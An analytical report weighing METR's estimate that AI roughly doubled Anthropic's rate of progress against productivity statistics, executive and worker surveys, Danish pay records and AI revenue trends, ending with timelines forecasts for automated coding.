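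METR took no payment beyond free tokens. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose the removal and to share its highest-level conclusions. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

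The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with their earlier rate of increase since March 2024. Such an index has no meaningful doubling time, but its slopes in two periods can be compared. This comparison assumes that a point represents the same gain in capability anywhere on the scale, which Lewis disputes.

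| Version of the estimate | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The main estimate means that in one year Anthropic made nearly as much progress as it would have made in two years at the earlier rate. The lowest estimate across analyses, 1.1 times the earlier rate, would mean almost no acceleration. After weighing everything it saw, METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

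Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The estimate also depends on models outsiders cannot test. Mowshowitz points out that adding newer internal models raised Anthropic's figure from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, the data could also fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace.

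### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR tentatively thinks that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress became 1.9 times as fast, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

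Kwa's 1.77 is the speed of research, meaning the search for better algorithms and methods, while METR's similar number is the speed at which finished models improve. Better models come from both research and larger training runs, so if training computation grows no faster than before, research has to speed up by more than the models do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that research would have to go 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. On the same assumptions, Kwa's 1.77 would make overall progress about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

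Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, uses a wider range for the research speed-up, 2 to 3 times, and assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally. Under that assumption, researcher uplift must be the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Sustaining the faster pace also takes more and more labour because the easiest improvements are made first, so Cotra thinks the uplift now needed may be about 10 times.

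Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match. But such reports are weak support, because developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Either researchers gain several times more than Kwa's model implies, perhaps because AI now helps with much more than code, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR believes.

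Computing power for experiments could account for part of the difference. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy them more computing power, and that counting this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. As a simple illustration, if labour and research computing had grown by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of their joint effect under Greenblatt's exponents, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. METR ruled out training computation, but that is separate from computing for experiments.

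Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the opposite view of the inputs, that growth in labour accelerated and growth in computing power did not. If so, shortages of computing power have held research back less than some economists expected, though they might still hold it back later. Davidson also thinks some of the speed-up came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's spending on research computing is public, but the split between experiments and training runs is not, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement about inputs. The answer also depends partly on definitions, because Anthropic may have bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers faster.

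### Anthropic's lower estimate

Anthropic has been more cautious than METR in public. In April 2026 it said AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace, and that the gains were mostly in engineering, not research judgement. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI-assisted research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In late September, the system card for Opus 5.5 gave a speedup factor of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz.

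The private version of the August report was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using numbers in that version, METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator. The disagreement is therefore much smaller than the public statements suggest, and well within METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

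The baseline may also explain some of it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research, and comparing with the fastest earlier period gives a lower ratio than comparing with an average one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By the time of its prospectus, Anthropic expected that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

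### Benchmarks at both ends

According to AP's (2026) summary, METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to wider usefulness uncertain. The measure of progress, AECI, combines benchmark scores, many of which are close to their maximum, so the assessment is not independent evidence that benchmark gains have economic value. If AI helped Anthropic's researchers produce more training tasks that a program can grade, AECI could rise faster even if the models became no better at work without clear answers.

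Anthropic's tests show how different those two kinds of ability can be. The company asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic also gave models the records of real research sessions up to a point where the researcher had gone off course. Another copy of Claude judged that Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. When the researcher's next step was good, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

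Revenue is measured independently of benchmarks. Anthropic's revenue run rate grew ninefold during 2025 and ninefold again in the first ten months of 2026. Its doubling time fell from 3.8 months to about 3.2, so revenue growth sped up by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.9 for the benchmark index. Revenue also depends on competition, shortages of computing power and the spread of older models to new customers, so the smaller speedup does not show that METR's figure is too high. But it also does not independently support that figure, as a similar speedup in revenue would have.

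## National productivity figures and firms' own reports

US labour productivity has grown faster since 2022 than in the decade before, but growth has slowed since 2024 even though AI models have improved. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth at 3.2% in 2024, 2.3% in 2025 and 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about sixtyfold between the start of 2024 and October 2026.

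Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. The Bureau calculates it for nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of GDP. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. At those rates, output per hour doubles every 32 years instead of every 47. But 2.2% is also the average since 1947, so recent growth is high only in comparison with the weak growth of 2007 to 2019.

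The Bureau of Labor Statistics often revises its productivity figures. In early March 2026, it estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.8% in the last quarter of 2025. Less than three weeks later, the estimate was 1.8%, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026).

| Period | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.1% | 2.3% |
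| Fourth quarter of 2025, annual rate | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026, annual rate | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 3.6% | due 8 December |

The 3.6% figure for the latest quarter is therefore weak evidence. Even the yearly figures changed by 0.2 points, which could be as large as AI's entire effect on productivity in a year.

### The dispute over the pickup

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, is the best-known optimist. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes him as saying "we're creating the potential to have massive productivity gains". Others think the gains are already visible. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, wrote in March 2026 that a large upward revision to the national data showed signs of them. Imas had previously thought that the gains found in individual workplaces had not yet reached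 the national figures.

Differences between industries provide some evidence that AI is raising productivity. The Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, compared industries' productivity growth from late 2023 to mid-2025 with the share of their firms that used AI. Productivity grew about two percentage points a year faster in industries where that share was ten points higher.

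AI is unlikely to have caused all of that difference. If it had, and the firms that adopted AI were of average size, their productivity would have to grow about 20 percentage points a year faster than that of other firms. Trials find an average one-time gain of 17%. Industries that were already growing fast, such as software, probably adopted AI sooner.

AI use explains even less about which industries drove the national pickup, accounting for under 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution changed from the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose by more than that of the information sector, which uses more AI. Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, made a similar comparison of broad sectors and found a positive relationship that could be due to chance. Retail weakens the relationship most because its productivity sped up a lot with little AI use. Leaving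 retail out more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson warns against dropping a sector because it doesn't fit.

The main argument against AI as the original cause is that productivity growth picked up too early. Syverson dates the faster growth from mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released and while spending on AI was still small. Workers had been changing jobs and starting businesses at unusual rates during the pandemic, which may have moved people into more productive work. Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) agree in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most of the pickup predates generative AI. They still expect large and lasting gains later, so they disagree with the optimists mainly about when the gains begin.

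Building data centres can also raise measured productivity before anyone uses them. Suppose an economy produces $100 of output in 100 hours, and new data centres add $1 of output but only 0.2 hours of work. Output per hour rises by 0.8%, although no one works any faster. *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth*, a commentary from the asset manager GSFM, argues that much recent growth came from this kind of investment, while employment hardly rose. The effect is smaller than the spending suggests, because imported chips do not count as US output.

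The business cycle can have a similar effect. When sales rise faster than hiring, existing staff work harder and machines stand idle less often. Economists try to remove both influences with utilization-adjusted total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together and corrects for how intensively firms use them. GSFM reports that the San Francisco Fed's version of this measure has been slowing. Syverson, however, finds that total factor productivity has grown faster since 2022, just as labour productivity has. They may disagree because of the correction for intensity or because they emphasise different months. The pickup began too early for AI to have started it, but AI could be helping to sustain it now.

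### How large an effect to expect

A rule named after the economist Charles Hulten gives a rough idea of how much a new technology should add to productivity:

gain for the economy ≈ share of costs affected × saving on those costs

If AI affects work that makes up 5% of all costs and makes that work 30% cheaper, the level of productivity rises once, by 5% × 30%, or 1.5%. Spread over ten years, that would add 0.15 percentage points a year to growth, less than the latest revision to the figure for 2025.

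The share of work that AI affects limits the productivity gain, as it does in a programmer's job. Making that work completely free would raise the gain only to about 5%, and a larger gain would require AI to spread to other work. Longer time horizons should help it spread, since agents can take on tasks that were previously too long for them, but no benchmark measures what share of an economy's costs those tasks make up.

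Forecasters who use the rule disagree mainly about that share and the saving. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US total factor productivity by at most 0.66% in ten years. With a 30% saving, this implies that AI affects only 2.2% of costs. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu with different numbers and reached a very different forecast. *Firm Data on AI* also cites Briggs and Kodnani's forecast that generative AI could raise annual US labour productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points for a decade.

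Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey data imply that AI helped with 6.3% of US work hours in the second quarter of 2026. Pay makes up about 53% of the value of business output, so those hours represent roughly 3.3% of costs. Saving 30% of those costs would raise productivity by roughly 1.0%, or an average of 0.3 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release. That is less than half of the 0.7-point rise in growth that Syverson describes.

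The 30% is hypothetical, and the gain appears in output only if people use the time they save for other work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that some estimates assume they do. The rule also leaves out products that nobody could make before. Still, the calculation shows that AI could be saving its users a good deal of time without a noticeable change in the national figures.

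AI companies' sales are also still tiny compared with the economy. You and Bye estimate that the whole generative AI market is worth almost $200 billion a year, around one-thousandth of world output. If customers gained five times what they paid, the benefit would be about 0.5% of world output. Growing from one-thousandth to 1% of world output would take more than three doublings, or about 17 months if the market doubled every five months, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's quarterly revenue does.

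Rapid growth in AI sales need not raise GDP by the same amount. When a law firm buys $1 million of AI services, national accountants treat the purchase as a cost of producing legal advice. The AI company adds more to GDP and the law firm adds less, until the law firm produces more or cuts other costs. You and Bye calculate that revenue tripling every year would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, though they call the extrapolation very naive. AI revenue can therefore grow very quickly for several years before it adds much to GDP.

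### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives whether AI had changed their firms' productivity. Their working paper, which the National Bureau of Economic Research circulated in February 2026, covers nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Central banks ran the American, British and German surveys between November 2025 and January 2026, and Macquarie University ran the Australian one. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers.

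Most of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not changed sales per employee over the past three years. The average reported gain was 0.29%, or about 0.1% a year. If all of that gain came from the 11% of firms that noticed an effect, their average gain was 2.6%.

The averages depend on how the researchers converted the answers into numbers. Executives chose between no effect, a change of up to 5% and a change of more than 5%, in either direction. The researchers counted a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, so a company that doubled its output per employee would count as a gain of 7.5%. Some executives may have answered "no effect" because they could not see a 1% gain in sales that rise and fall by much more for other reasons.

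The sample looks reliable. Sales and employment at the US and UK firms have followed national trends for a decade, and executives have forecast both fairly accurately. But good sales forecasts are only limited evidence that executives can estimate AI's effect. They can read sales from the accounts, but to estimate AI's effect they have to guess what sales would have been without it.

The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, almost five times the gain they have seen so far. US executives expect 2.3%, or about 0.75 percentage points a year, which would be clearly visible in national growth if it came on top of current trends. But 60% of executives across the four countries expect no effect.

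Only the UK survey had asked these questions before. Between early 2025 and the winter of 2025–26, the gain British executives expected over three years rose from 1.5% to 1.9%. The researchers plan to repeat all four surveys twice a year, which will show whether the reported gains reach the expected ones.

A US survey published in August 2026, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues), was more positive. Executives reported productivity gains, but the measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones. The gains seemed to come mostly from innovation and higher demand, and less from lower costs. If so, Hulten's rule would leave out part of them, because it counts only savings on existing work. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that firms also mention AI more often when they discuss productivity with investors, but firms have an obvious reason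 to sound optimistic on those calls.

### What Danish pay records show

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares what workers in Denmark said about AI with official records of their pay and hours. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could easily affect, including accounting, customer support, software development and teaching. Statistics Denmark linked the workers' answers to monthly records up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

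The workers who used chatbots earned more than similar colleagues who did not, by about 9% where employers encouraged chatbot use and 4% elsewhere. But these workers had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how each group's earnings had changed since November 2022, and the difference disappeared. They could rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2%. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day or who said they saved more than an hour a day.

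Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not hire or dismiss people at a different rate either, overall or among early-career workers.

Productivity could have risen even though pay was stable. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported average time savings of 3%. If workers received half of such a gain as higher pay, their earnings would rise by 1.5%, which is too small for the later version to rule out. A gain of 15%, like the one in the customer support study, would be easier to detect, because earnings would rise by 3% even if workers received only a fifth of it.

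Comparing users with non-users would also miss any change that affected both equally. But the 11 occupations' combined share of national hours and earnings stayed at about 20%, so a large shared effect is unlikely.

In Denmark, chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users after ChatGPT's release. The earnings of the users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. This is weaker evidence that AI raises pay, because people often change occupation to earn more anyway.

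As with many of the trials, the study's biggest limitation for judging AI today is its age. Time horizons have doubled more than five times since its records ended, and the records contain almost nothing about coding agents. The results are therefore poor evidence about what agents are doing now, though they are good evidence that two years of widespread chatbot use had little effect on pay.

### The productivity J-curve

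In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Fortune (2026) reports that commentators now apply the remark to AI. Productivity growth eventually rose to nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004. Brynjolfsson, Syverson and Daniel Rock have since proposed that official figures at first understate the benefits of a major technology and later overstate them, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve.

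The error comes from investments that statisticians do not count. Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $100 of output an hour, and it moves five employees from serving customers to redesigning its work around AI. Measured output falls to $95. If those five had built an office, statisticians would have counted it as output, but they don't count a better way of organising the firm, so its productivity appears to have fallen by 5%.

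If the new organisation later raises output to $108 with the same 100 employees, measured productivity rises by almost 14% from its low point. Part of that rise is a return on the earlier investment, but statisticians never recorded the investment, so they attribute the whole rise to productivity.

In the early phase,

measured output = true output × (1 − i)

where i is the share of output that goes into uncounted investment. Growth looks too slow only while i is rising. If i goes from zero to 1% in a year, measured growth is about one point too low. If it then stays at 1%, the next year's growth is correct, although the level of output is still understated. To hide one point of growth a year for five years, uncounted investment would have to reach about 5% of output. Since pay is roughly half of output, that is equivalent to about one employee in eleven working full time on the reorganisation.

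Danish data provide some evidence that such work exists. Among the new tasks that workers attributed to AI, about 26% involved fitting it into the workplace, which could raise productivity later. Another 35% involved checking AI's output or making sure its use followed the rules. Much of that work will continue for as long as the firm uses AI, so not all of it should count as investment. Humlum and Vestergaard see the J-curve as one possible explanation for their results, but they did not measure how much working time these tasks took.

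The theory is hard to test with national data alone because slow growth would fit its early phase and fast growth its later one. US productivity growth has risen since 2022, which could mean that the gains have begun or that other causes have hidden an initial dip. Syverson thinks it is too early to say where the economy is on the curve. With earlier technologies, productivity growth could be understated for well over a decade, so he does not treat persistently slow growth as evidence against AI's benefits.

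Direct records of how employees spend their time would be a better test. If they showed that firms devote only 0.2% of output to reorganising around AI, the J-curve could not explain why a gain of several percent was missing from the productivity figures. Researchers could also follow firms that finished reorganising early. If, after a period fixed in advance, those firms still produced no more per employee than similar firms, the later rise in productivity that the J-curve predicts would not have happened.

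Firms that cut back on reorganisation would allow an even quicker test. Their employees would return to work that statisticians count, so measured productivity should rise almost at once, even before the new organisation brings any benefit. If productivity did not rise, either those firms had spent much less on reorganisation than the theory requires, or their employees had no productive work to return to.

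## What the indicators share and where they part

Benchmark results and AI sales have both been growing several-fold a year, while measures of what people produce with AI have mostly grown far more slowly. In this table, "too fast" means the distortion probably makes growth look faster than it is, and "too slow" means the opposite.

| Indicator | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Main distortion and its direction |
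|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | From 2019 | 3.6-fold | 6.5 months | Clean tasks: level too high, effect on growth unclear |
| METR's time horizon | From 2023 | 6.9-fold | 4.3 months | The same |
| METR's newer, longer tasks | To November 2026 | 10-fold | 3.6 months | Estimated human times: possibly too fast |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | From September 2024 | 14 points | None | Mostly maths and coding: too fast for other work |
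| Cost of fixed performance | April 2024 to November 2025 | Falls 5- to 10-fold | Halves in 3.6 to 5.2 months | Customers switch to newer models: overstates their savings |
| Capacity to run agents | Year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months | Modelled, not counted: unclear |
| Run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | 2025 | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months | Price cuts: too slow. Investors' money: too fast |
| Run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | January to October 2026 | 5.9-fold | 4.7 months | The same |
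| Cursor's revenue | January 2025 to February 2026 | 16-fold | 3.0 months | Tiny starting point: too fast for the whole market |
| Google's API tokens | Year to third quarter of 2026 | 4.5-fold | 5.5 months | Longer requests: too fast |
| Typical firm's AI spending per employee | July to October 2026 | 3.3-fold | 7 months | Sample of keen firms: too fast |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | Year to September 2026 | 1.5-fold | 20 months | Ceiling on users: too slow |
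| Share of US workers using AI | Year to August 2026 | 3 points | None | Ceiling of 100%: too slow |
| Merged code per Anthropic engineer | Late 2025 to mid-2026 | 10-fold | 3.6 months | Counts lines, not value: too fast |
| Self-reported value uplift | March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.5-fold (gain above 1: 3.3-fold) | 19 months (gain: 7 months) | Exaggeration: level too high |
| Uplift in METR's trials | Early to late 2025 | 1.45-fold between trials | None | Withheld tasks: too slow |
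| Gain in GitHub developers' releases | 2022 to 2025 | 1.4-fold | 23 months | Users chose the tools: probably too fast |
| Speed uplift on fixed short tasks | Models from late 2022 to 2025 | 1.09-fold | 8 years | Chat window only: too slow for agents |
| Danish chatbot users' earnings | November 2022 to December 2024 | Under 1% | None | Ends before coding agents: too slow |
| Executives' reports of AI's effect | Three years to early 2026 | 0.1% | None | Small gains are hard to notice: too slow |
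| US output per hour | Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 33 years | Many other causes: either direction |

Nearly all the doubling times under eight months describe AI itself or purchases of it. The exceptions are Anthropic's merged code, which includes unneeded lines, and the gain that workers report, which grows much more slowly when measured in another unit. Correcting the distortions would narrow the gap between purchases and output but probably not close it. If the gain in GitHub releases grew twice as fast as measured, it would still take almost a year to double, nearly three times as long as METR's time horizon takes.

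### One survey in three units

The median estimates of value uplift in METR's survey of technical workers grow at different rates in different units.

| Unit | March 2025 | March 2026 | March 2027 (forecast) | Doubling time, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 19 months |
| Gain above 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 7 months |
| Share of value that depends on AI | 23% | 50% | 60% | 11 months |

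The multiplier grew by 54%, while the gain more than tripled. The last row, 1 − 1/uplift, is the share of the work's value that depends on AI, which is half at an uplift of 2. Depending on the measure used, the same answers could suggest that benefits grow more than half as fast as capability, as measured by METR's time horizon, or less than a quarter as fast.

It makes sense to compare productivity figures with the uplift multiplier and AI revenue with the gain from AI, since revenue and the gain are both zero without AI. Suppose a worker would produce $100,000 worth of output a year without AI. An uplift of 1.3 raises that to $130,000, and an uplift of 2 raises it to $200,000. Measured productivity would grow by 54% between the two. An employer deciding how much to pay for AI would care about its contribution, which grew from $30,000 to $100,000. The reported gain thus grew 3.3-fold in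 a year, while revenue grew nearly fivefold in 2025. These are reasonably close, since revenue also came from new users.

However, the gain magnifies errors when uplift is near 1. If uplift in March 2025 was really 1.1, the gain grew tenfold over the following year, while the multiplier grew by 82%. If uplift was 1.5, the gain only doubled, and the multiplier grew by 33%.

### Whether one delay fits

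Benchmark progress sped up in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI previewed the first one that September. Revenue grew somewhat faster in 2025 than in 2024, and the clearest acceleration came around the turn of 2026, about 15 months after the preview. Self-reported uplift rose at some point between March 2025 and March 2026, 6 to 18 months after the preview.

A delay of about a year therefore fits all three, but mainly because the data are too coarse to rule it out. The survey covers only two past dates, so it cannot show whether or when uplift began to rise faster. The yearly revenue figures would also fit a delay of a few months followed by a separate jump when coding agents improved.

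Anthropic added $6.8 billion to its quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and $5.4 billion in the third. *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) broke an early version of these figures down by month and concluded that revenue had barely grown from July to September. Meanwhile, the length of tasks that models could complete was still doubling every 3.6 months.

With a one-year delay, that quarter's revenue should have reflected benchmark progress in the third quarter of 2025. But progress was not slow then either. The time horizon of Anthropic's best models doubled about every 3.7 months between February and November 2025. A shorter or slightly longer delay doesn't explain the slow revenue growth, because the benchmark trends show no clear slow stretch in those two years.

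Varied delays can't explain Anthropic's revenue either, even if some customers respond within days and others after two years. Revenue would then depend on an average of past capability, which would be smoother than capability itself. But Anthropic's revenue was much less smooth than the benchmarks, with quarterly growth falling from 144% to 47%, so something other than delay must have caused that fall.

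The size of Anthropic's slowdown also depends on the period of comparison. According to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), second-quarter revenue was more than 14 times its level a year earlier. The third-quarter multiple was about 12, so the year-to-year slowdown was slight, even though the quarter-to-quarter slowdown was severe. The October rebound, when the run rate rose by $10 billion, needs similar caution because a short burst of spending can inflate the run rate. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage fees by 13, so $100 million of unusual spending in that period would add $1.3 billion.

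Anthropic's costs that quarter are some evidence against a general lack of demand. It relied on short-term computing, which "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term supply, according to the filing quoted by Nolan. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. A company with idle chips would be unlikely to pay more for short-term computing, although some of the capacity may have gone to research instead of customers.

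### What each explanation covers

Slow diffusion best explains the adoption surveys and the national figures, because most workers and firms still use AI lightly or not at all. It may also explain part of Anthropic's growth. Ehsan reports that the number of customers paying $100,000 or more rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, about as fast as revenue grew. Because existing customers provided most of the growth, many of these must have already been customers a year earlier but spent less. They may have given AI to more employees or found more uses for better models.

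But diffusion cannot explain small gains among people who already have the tools. The developers in METR's first trial had Cursor, and most of Merali's consultants and analysts had a model in a chat window. Anthropic's researchers get new models before customers do, yet its models improve only about twice as fast as before.

Tasks that AI does not yet speed up are a better explanation for Anthropic, where engineers produce eight times as much code but still have to think, run experiments and wait for results. They also help explain why GitHub developers' commits rose far more than their releases, and why high scores on science questions have brought in little revenue. However, these tasks can keep uplift close to 1 but cannot push it below 1, because in the formula for a programmer's week, speeding up any part of the job, however small, gives an uplift above 1. METR's first trial measured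 0.84, so the tool must have wasted time. Merali's analysts are another exception, because the best model could do their whole task and people made its work worse.

Benchmark tasks may be cleaner than real work, which would help explain the wasted time. Developers had to repair code that would have passed an automatic test, and maintainers rejected about half of such code in METR's later review. Cleaner tasks would also explain why OpenAI's agents have much shorter time horizons on its employees' work than on METR's tasks. But these are differences in level, so they could explain slower economic growth only if the gap kept widening, which METR's data do not establish. Customers also pay for help with their own messy projects, and their spending has grown nearly as fast as benchmark performance. Some of them may be overestimating the benefit, as the developers in the first trial did.

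Errors in economic measures can easily change a comparison over a few months. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Adding Anthropic's $71 billion gave a combined run rate of $141 billion, up 34% since mid-August, which implies a doubling time of 3.5 months. OpenAI's later figure of $50 billion lowers the total to $121 billion and lengthens the doubling time to about seven months. Based on the first figure, revenue would have seemed to be keeping up with even the fastest benchmark estimate.

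Measurement problems may also partly explain why, as METR notes, surveys usually report larger gains than field experiments do. But apart from METR's own trials, most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so improvements in the tools could explain some of the difference. METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that collected both kinds of evidence on the same people and the same measure. The self-reports in that trial were far too high.

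No plausible measurement error would bring national productivity growth close to the rate of benchmark gains. Even if statisticians had missed as much growth as they recorded, US output per hour would have grown by only about 4% in the past year. The Danish results are also hard to dismiss as bad data, though they predate coding agents.

None of these explanations accounts for Anthropic's abrupt slowdown. Diffusion is usually gradual, and neither programmers' other duties nor METR's tasks changed much over one summer. Lower prices and customers' efforts to waste fewer tokens contributed, but competition and the fading of the first rush to coding agents seem more important. OpenAI's flat autumn also suggests customers pay for particular abilities. Forlini describes an early tester of GPT-6.2 who admired how it operated a computer but preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding.

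### Revenue as a gauge of capability

You and Bye treat revenue as evidence of how useful AI is in practice. Their best argument is that few technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue grow by over 100% a year, while OpenAI and Anthropic have done so with tens of billions. Each further year of such growth could therefore be evidence that AI will not slow down as other technologies have.

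*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* gives benchmark and revenue trends more weight than a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts, arguing that the respondents had probably thought little about AI's effect on economic growth. Technical obstacles or political intervention could still break the trend, but on this view, expecting a break is no longer the cautious position.

A commenter on the same essay objects that a revenue chart cannot show whether growth will continue, because that depends on what causes it. The commenter recalls a joke graph in The Economist that extrapolated the number of blades on a razor to predict when the first 14-bladed one would arrive. The objection is fair against extrapolation alone, but the loop that You and Bye describe between revenue, computing power and better models supplies a cause and explains why growth could continue. However, it does not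 predict how much revenue a given improvement should bring, so it is hard to test against a weak quarter.

AI Futures Project has tried to quantify that link. Its forecasts centre on the "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, and has since added a model that uses revenue. Revenue has one advantage over time horizons: it has no fixed upper limit, whereas METR ran short of long tasks.

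The group's ratio of a tenfold rise in revenue for every 15 ECI points can be turned around to estimate progress from revenue.

| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | Growth | ECI points implied |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.3-fold | 16 |
| OpenAI | 2.6-fold | 6 |
| Both together | 5.2-fold | 11 |
| Whichever company was larger | 4.5-fold | 10 |

The estimates range from less than half the measured rate of 14 points a year to slightly above it, depending on whose revenue is used. So even with good data, revenue is a rough gauge of a single year's progress. It is also unclear how much revenue a company would have when it first had an automated coder, since no company has one yet.

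Revenue has not changed the group's forecasts much. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The later update that added revenue moved the forecasts only slightly earlier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses deliberately conservative assumptions and puts the near-complete automation of AI research in late 2032. That milestone is more demanding than the automated coder, so the two forecasts are closer than their dates suggest.

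### Longer forecasts from the same kind of data

Revenue trends can also support much longer AI timelines. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, considers revenue probably the most reliable trend to extrapolate and prefers to use the published accounts of the chipmaker Nvidia. Erdil estimates that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a steady percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven to eight years. Since early 2023, however, its annualized revenue had grown by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion.

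Erdil expects something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% at each doubling, and gives a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. The best argument for a slowdown is the history of the internet. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

The same method can be applied to OpenAI and Anthropic by starting from their combined run rate of $131 billion in October 2026 and assuming the next doubling takes 7.5 months. If the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, every doubling takes 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as long as the last. The lower threshold in the table assumes AI companies collect a tenth of the value of the work.

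| Revenue when AI does all remote work | Steady growth | Growth slows by 30% per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| $20 trillion | 4.5 years | 18 years |
| $2 trillion | 2.5 years | 4.5 years |

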